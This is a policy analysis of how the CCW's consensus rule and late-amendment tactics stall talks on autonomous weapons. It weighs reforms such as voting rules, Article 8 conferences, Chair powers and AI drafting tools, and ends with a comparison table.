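Ordinary software can compare two drafts word by word, and a language model can help with the slower work of interpreting the changes. A delegate can give the model the new draft, the previous one, earlier CCW reports and her government's instructions, then ask which changes matter and why. A useful answer would flag a change like the moved "human" in the September text, list the earlier texts in which the word applied to both nouns, and draft a question for the ministry.

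In the earlier example of 40 amendments, a tool that cuts the time to check each one from an hour to 15 minutes would let the two-person delegation check all 40 instead of 15. If nine amendments arrive in the last hour, the delegation could check four instead of one. A tool would do less for a delegate who is alone in the room, because she still has to listen and decide.

Large delegations can use the same tools to write amendments. If they propose 120 instead of 40, the two-person team with a tool can check 60, a larger share than before, but the other 60 would go unread, compared with 25 in the original example. The benefit to small states therefore depends on a limit on late amendments, which only a Chair or the meeting can set.

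Using these models also creates a security risk, because closed drafts and national instructions are sensitive and many of the best models belong to companies in the United States, one of the main parties to the dispute. A ministry can avoid this risk by running an openly available model on its own computers, though it would give up some quality and need technical staff. A model that relied on the automatic UN transcripts could also misreport a government's position, so a sensible delegation would use the model to decide what to read first and then check the official text.

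No trial has measured the effect of such tools on a CCW text, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and on their effects in other kinds of document work. They are still among the easiest reforms to adopt, because a delegation can start using one without permission.

### Voting on procedure, and voting after consensus fails

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences allow majority votes on procedure. Such a rule would have ended the observer dispute of November 2026 in minutes and allowed work to proceed at the two annual meetings that ended without agendas. If the number of meeting days counted as procedure, a vote could also have restored the three days that Russia removed from the 2019 programme. Russia would certainly have argued that it was substance, and the line is hard to draw. For example, the phrase "by consensus" in a mandate looks procedural but determines what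 the talks can produce.

Such a vote would not have kept "negotiate" in the November mandate, but a supermajority vote on substance might have. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations in September. If all 128 parties voted, a two-thirds majority would take 86 votes, leaving supporters 16 short. If only 100 voted, it would take 67, and the 70 would narrowly win. Supporters therefore could not be sure of a two-thirds majority, and uncertainty like this is a practical reason why nobody called for a vote.

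The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, offers a good example of voting as a last resort. For more than a decade, a handful of governments had blocked a procedure for checking compliance. In 2019 the parties adopted it by a very large majority vote, and governments that disliked it could opt out. The treaty survived, but no military power's weapons were at stake, so the case is only a partial guide to how Russia or the United States would react to a vote in the CCW.

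The usual objection is that votes may drive out the main military powers. The record of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties supports this, though these states can already decline any CCW protocol they dislike. If they left, the CCW would lose their participation in negotiations and their commitment to the mild rules they might have accepted. WTO members have a right to vote but rarely use it, which suggests that a CCW voting rule would also change states' behaviour only if it were used early and successfully.

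### Reasons, and the gavel

Some governments would like an objecting state to explain itself on the record. The General Assembly has had a similar procedure since 2022. It meets automatically whenever a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto, so that the member can explain its vote. Russia and the United States have both continued to cast vetoes. Having to explain an objection is unlikely to deter a government that is proud of its position.

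A Chair can still use the reasons delegations give for their objections. If a delegation objects that a term has no agreed meaning in law, she can propose a definition, but she can do little with "our position has not changed." Asking every delegation that shares an objection to say so would also make it harder for governments to stay silent and let Russia object for them. This would address only the hidden support for a veto, and the states it exposes may harden their positions in public.

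A Chair can go further and declare consensus despite one state's objection, as presidents of climate conferences have done. Overruling Russia or the United States would risk that state blocking the next agenda in retaliation. A President would also have to be willing to take the blame. Few governments want the post, and expecting Presidents to overrule objections would be unlikely to attract more candidates.

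### A mandate that continues by default

Under a continuing mandate, talks would go on unless the parties agreed to stop them, so the majority could turn down a poor mandate without losing the GGE. On the earlier scale, the majority would accept even a 1 because failure was worth 0. If it valued another year of talks on the existing draft at 1.5, it would refuse a 1. The blocking state would still accept nothing above 2, so the majority's worst likely result would rise from 1 to 1.5 and its best would stay at 2.

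Making a negotiating body permanent does not guarantee progress. The UN's new Global Mechanism on the security of information technology is a standing body that decides by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, that meeting in 2026 ended without final agreement on an agenda or on who would help run the talks. The Conference on Disarmament has no expiry date, and it has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. A permanent GGE could likewise continue indefinitely while achieving little. It would also make it harder for frustrated governments to argue that the CCW has had its chance.

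### Article 8 and talks outside the CCW

The Convention provides one way around the veto that needs no reform. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended it to governments three months before the Review Conference, in case they could not agree on a mandate. Under Article 8, the UN Secretary-General would write to all the parties about a proposed protocol. If at least 65 agreed, he would have to convene a conference, which states outside the Convention could also attend.

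The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted in September would exceed the 65 needed under Article 8. Many of them also supported a joint statement saying they are ready for negotiations "within the CCW", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records, and an Article 8 conference would meet that description. But a joint statement is easier to support than a formal letter. A government absent from a consensus meeting counts as agreeing, whereas one that never replies to an Article 8 letter presumably cannot count towards the 65. Supporters would have to chase thinly staffed ministries for replies.

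The Article 8 route would remove the veto over starting negotiations, which Russia used in November, but it would not clearly remove the veto over the result. Opponents would say that the conference must adopt a protocol by consensus, and supporters would cite the UN lawyers' 1995 advice to the contrary. The dispute might take up much of the first week.

Both Løvold and the Norwegian Red Cross have pointed governments towards a separate treaty process. In March, months before the November conference, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in den Bosch's warning that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if there was no agreement in Geneva.

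Such a threat had been credible before. When six states proposed talks on cluster munitions at the 2006 Review Conference, 27 governments soon backed them, according to Reaching Critical Will. The European Union put forward a weaker text that did not mention negotiations, although 17 of the 27 were EU members. Norway started separate talks anyway, and they produced a treaty 18 months later. Support for binding rules on autonomous weapons is already far wider, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor at the Review Conference. But no government has come forward to host and pay for the talks, set a date, and carry on without the military powers.

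After the 2021 conference, Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* of "new hope for the start of treaty negotiations in 2022". Five years later negotiations had still not started, so opponents may reasonably discount the next announcement until they see an invitation.

The General Assembly could also call a conference. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold's report. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The timing was bad for the sponsors, because the committee voted before the Review Conference had decided anything. In 2027 the committee would normally meet after the GGE's August session, so the sponsors will know what the GGE has produced before they draft their next resolution. They could say in March that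 a poor result in August will lead to a conference mandate in October. The states that object would then face a worse default outcome, the only change that moved the blocking state's limit in the bargaining example.

### How a consensus body can change without consensus

Most of the reforms that weaken the veto need the agreement of the states that use it. The CCW's rules of procedure come up for confirmation repeatedly. A UN transcript shows that the committee that prepared the 2026 Review Conference had to confirm rules dating from the 2016 conference, and Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* lists the rules of procedure on the GGE's provisional agenda for 2026. Reformers can propose a change when the rules come up, but any state can also withhold its consent, and so far Russia has used the opportunity more than the reformers have.

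Supporters of a treaty could also refuse to confirm the rules unless they changed. Panama threatened something similar at the climate talks in Antalya. But the tactic suits states that don't need the meeting, and a treaty's supporters usually need it more than its opponents do.

A reform that willing governments adopt among themselves is more promising. Seventy governments could promise one another not to join a consensus on wording their delegates first saw less than 12 hours earlier. They would not need anyone else's permission, and any one of them could enforce the promise by using its veto under the consensus rule to resist attrition tactics. The weakness is that governments may lack the resolve to object, as Switzerland and Brazil did when they accepted the September report. Løvold had predicted in October that the opponents' success would depend on whether the majority could hold together,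 and this promise would test that early, on a small point.

### What a Chair could do alone in March and August 2027

A Chair controls the drafts, the order of speakers and the timetable within the official hours, so she could make several of the reforms against attrition herself. She could mark every draft with a number and time and show all the changes on it, as the 2019 Chair did on screen for Russia's amendments. She could also move the evening consultations into the main room, ask for written proposals by Wednesday, and end both sessions at six on Friday, because the GGE can resume the work in 2028.

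The Chair could also prepare delegations better. In 2024 the Chair published guiding questions, a compilation of the replies, and background papers on existing law (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). These give ministries without a weapons lawyer a starting point. Briefings in New York reach some governments that have no mission in Geneva. The Chair has spoken there on the margins of the First Committee (UNODA, *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*) and at the General Assembly's own consultations (in den Bosch, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

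The Chair could not impose a binding freeze, add meeting days, call a vote with any confidence, or admit remote delegates over an objection. All her plans also depend on the GGE adopting its agenda on the first morning. If Russia sets conditions again, she may do best to note them and move on, as in den Bosch did. If she closes on time, she should also expect complaints from both sides, with treaty supporters objecting to the lost hours and opponents to the precedent.

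### Decision rules in proposals for wider AI agreements

Few of the broader AI agreements that governments and campaigners have proposed since 2025 say how the parties would make decisions. For military AI, the most developed idea is a UN working group open to every state. Just Security reported in 2026 that most states at the June exchanges in Geneva wanted a new universal UN process, but that the choice between simple majority and consensus was still unsettled. It suggests that offering consensus, as Russia demands, could make Russia and the United States more open to taking part, though it expects the current US government to stay away in any case. The sponsors could therefore give every state a veto and still not get the United States to attend.

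The choice would affect autonomous weapons too. SIPRI warned in 2025 that states may be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the broader discussion of military AI. Merging the two under consensus would bring the CCW's main problem into a larger forum, and the only advantage might be that states would have more subjects to trade.

Outside the military field, the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel in August 2025. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a non-binding summary, so governments do not have to agree or vote on a text. In September 2025, scientists and former politicians published an open letter, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The letter specifies neither a forum nor a voting rule. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which excludes national defence,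 requires its parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any one of them can block the choice of a decision rule.

Drafters of such agreements can still choose a voting rule before anyone knows which side of a vote they will be on, when agreement is much easier. The CCW's parties lost that opportunity in 1980.

### The reforms compared

| Reform | Effect treated | Strength of evidence | Feasibility in the CCW |
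|---|---|---|---|
| No new wording in the last 24 hours | Attrition | Weak; a request by the Chair did not stop late changes in 2026 | Chair can ask, but cannot enforce it |
| Fixed closing hour, with unfinished items carried over | Attrition | Mixed; carry-over works in the climate talks, but overtime continues | Chair alone in 2027; dangerous in a mandate's last session |
| More meeting days and work between sessions | Attrition | Moderate for building support, weak for moving objectors | Formal days need consensus |
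| One drafting room at a time | Attrition | Weak, though the mechanism is plausible | Chair alone, at a cost in speed |
| Recorded drafting sessions | Attrition | Weak; some evidence that privacy helps | Objections likely; a change log is easier |
| Travel funds | Attrition | Good for attendance, none for wording | Needs donors only |
| Shared legal teams | Attrition | Similar services exist, without measured effects on texts | Any group of states |
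| Remote participation | Attrition | Weak | Objections likely |
| AI tools for amendments | Attrition | No trial in the CCW | Any delegation |
| Majority votes on agenda and procedure | Veto | Good in other forums | Low; needs a President and a majority willing to vote |
| Supermajority vote after consensus fails | Veto | Good for passing texts, poor for keeping military powers | Very low |
| Reasoned objections on the record | Veto, mainly hidden ones | Weak; public explanations have not stopped Security Council vetoes | Chair can ask for reasons |
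| Declaring consensus over one objector | Veto | Mixed; it has worked against weaker states and led to retaliation | Low against a major power |
| Mandate that continues by default | Both | Mixed; permanent bodies survive but often stall | Needs consensus |
| Article 8 conference | Veto over starting talks | Sound legal basis, uncertain voting rule | 65 parties |
| Separate treaty process | Veto | Strong for the text, weak for membership | Any willing host with enough partners |
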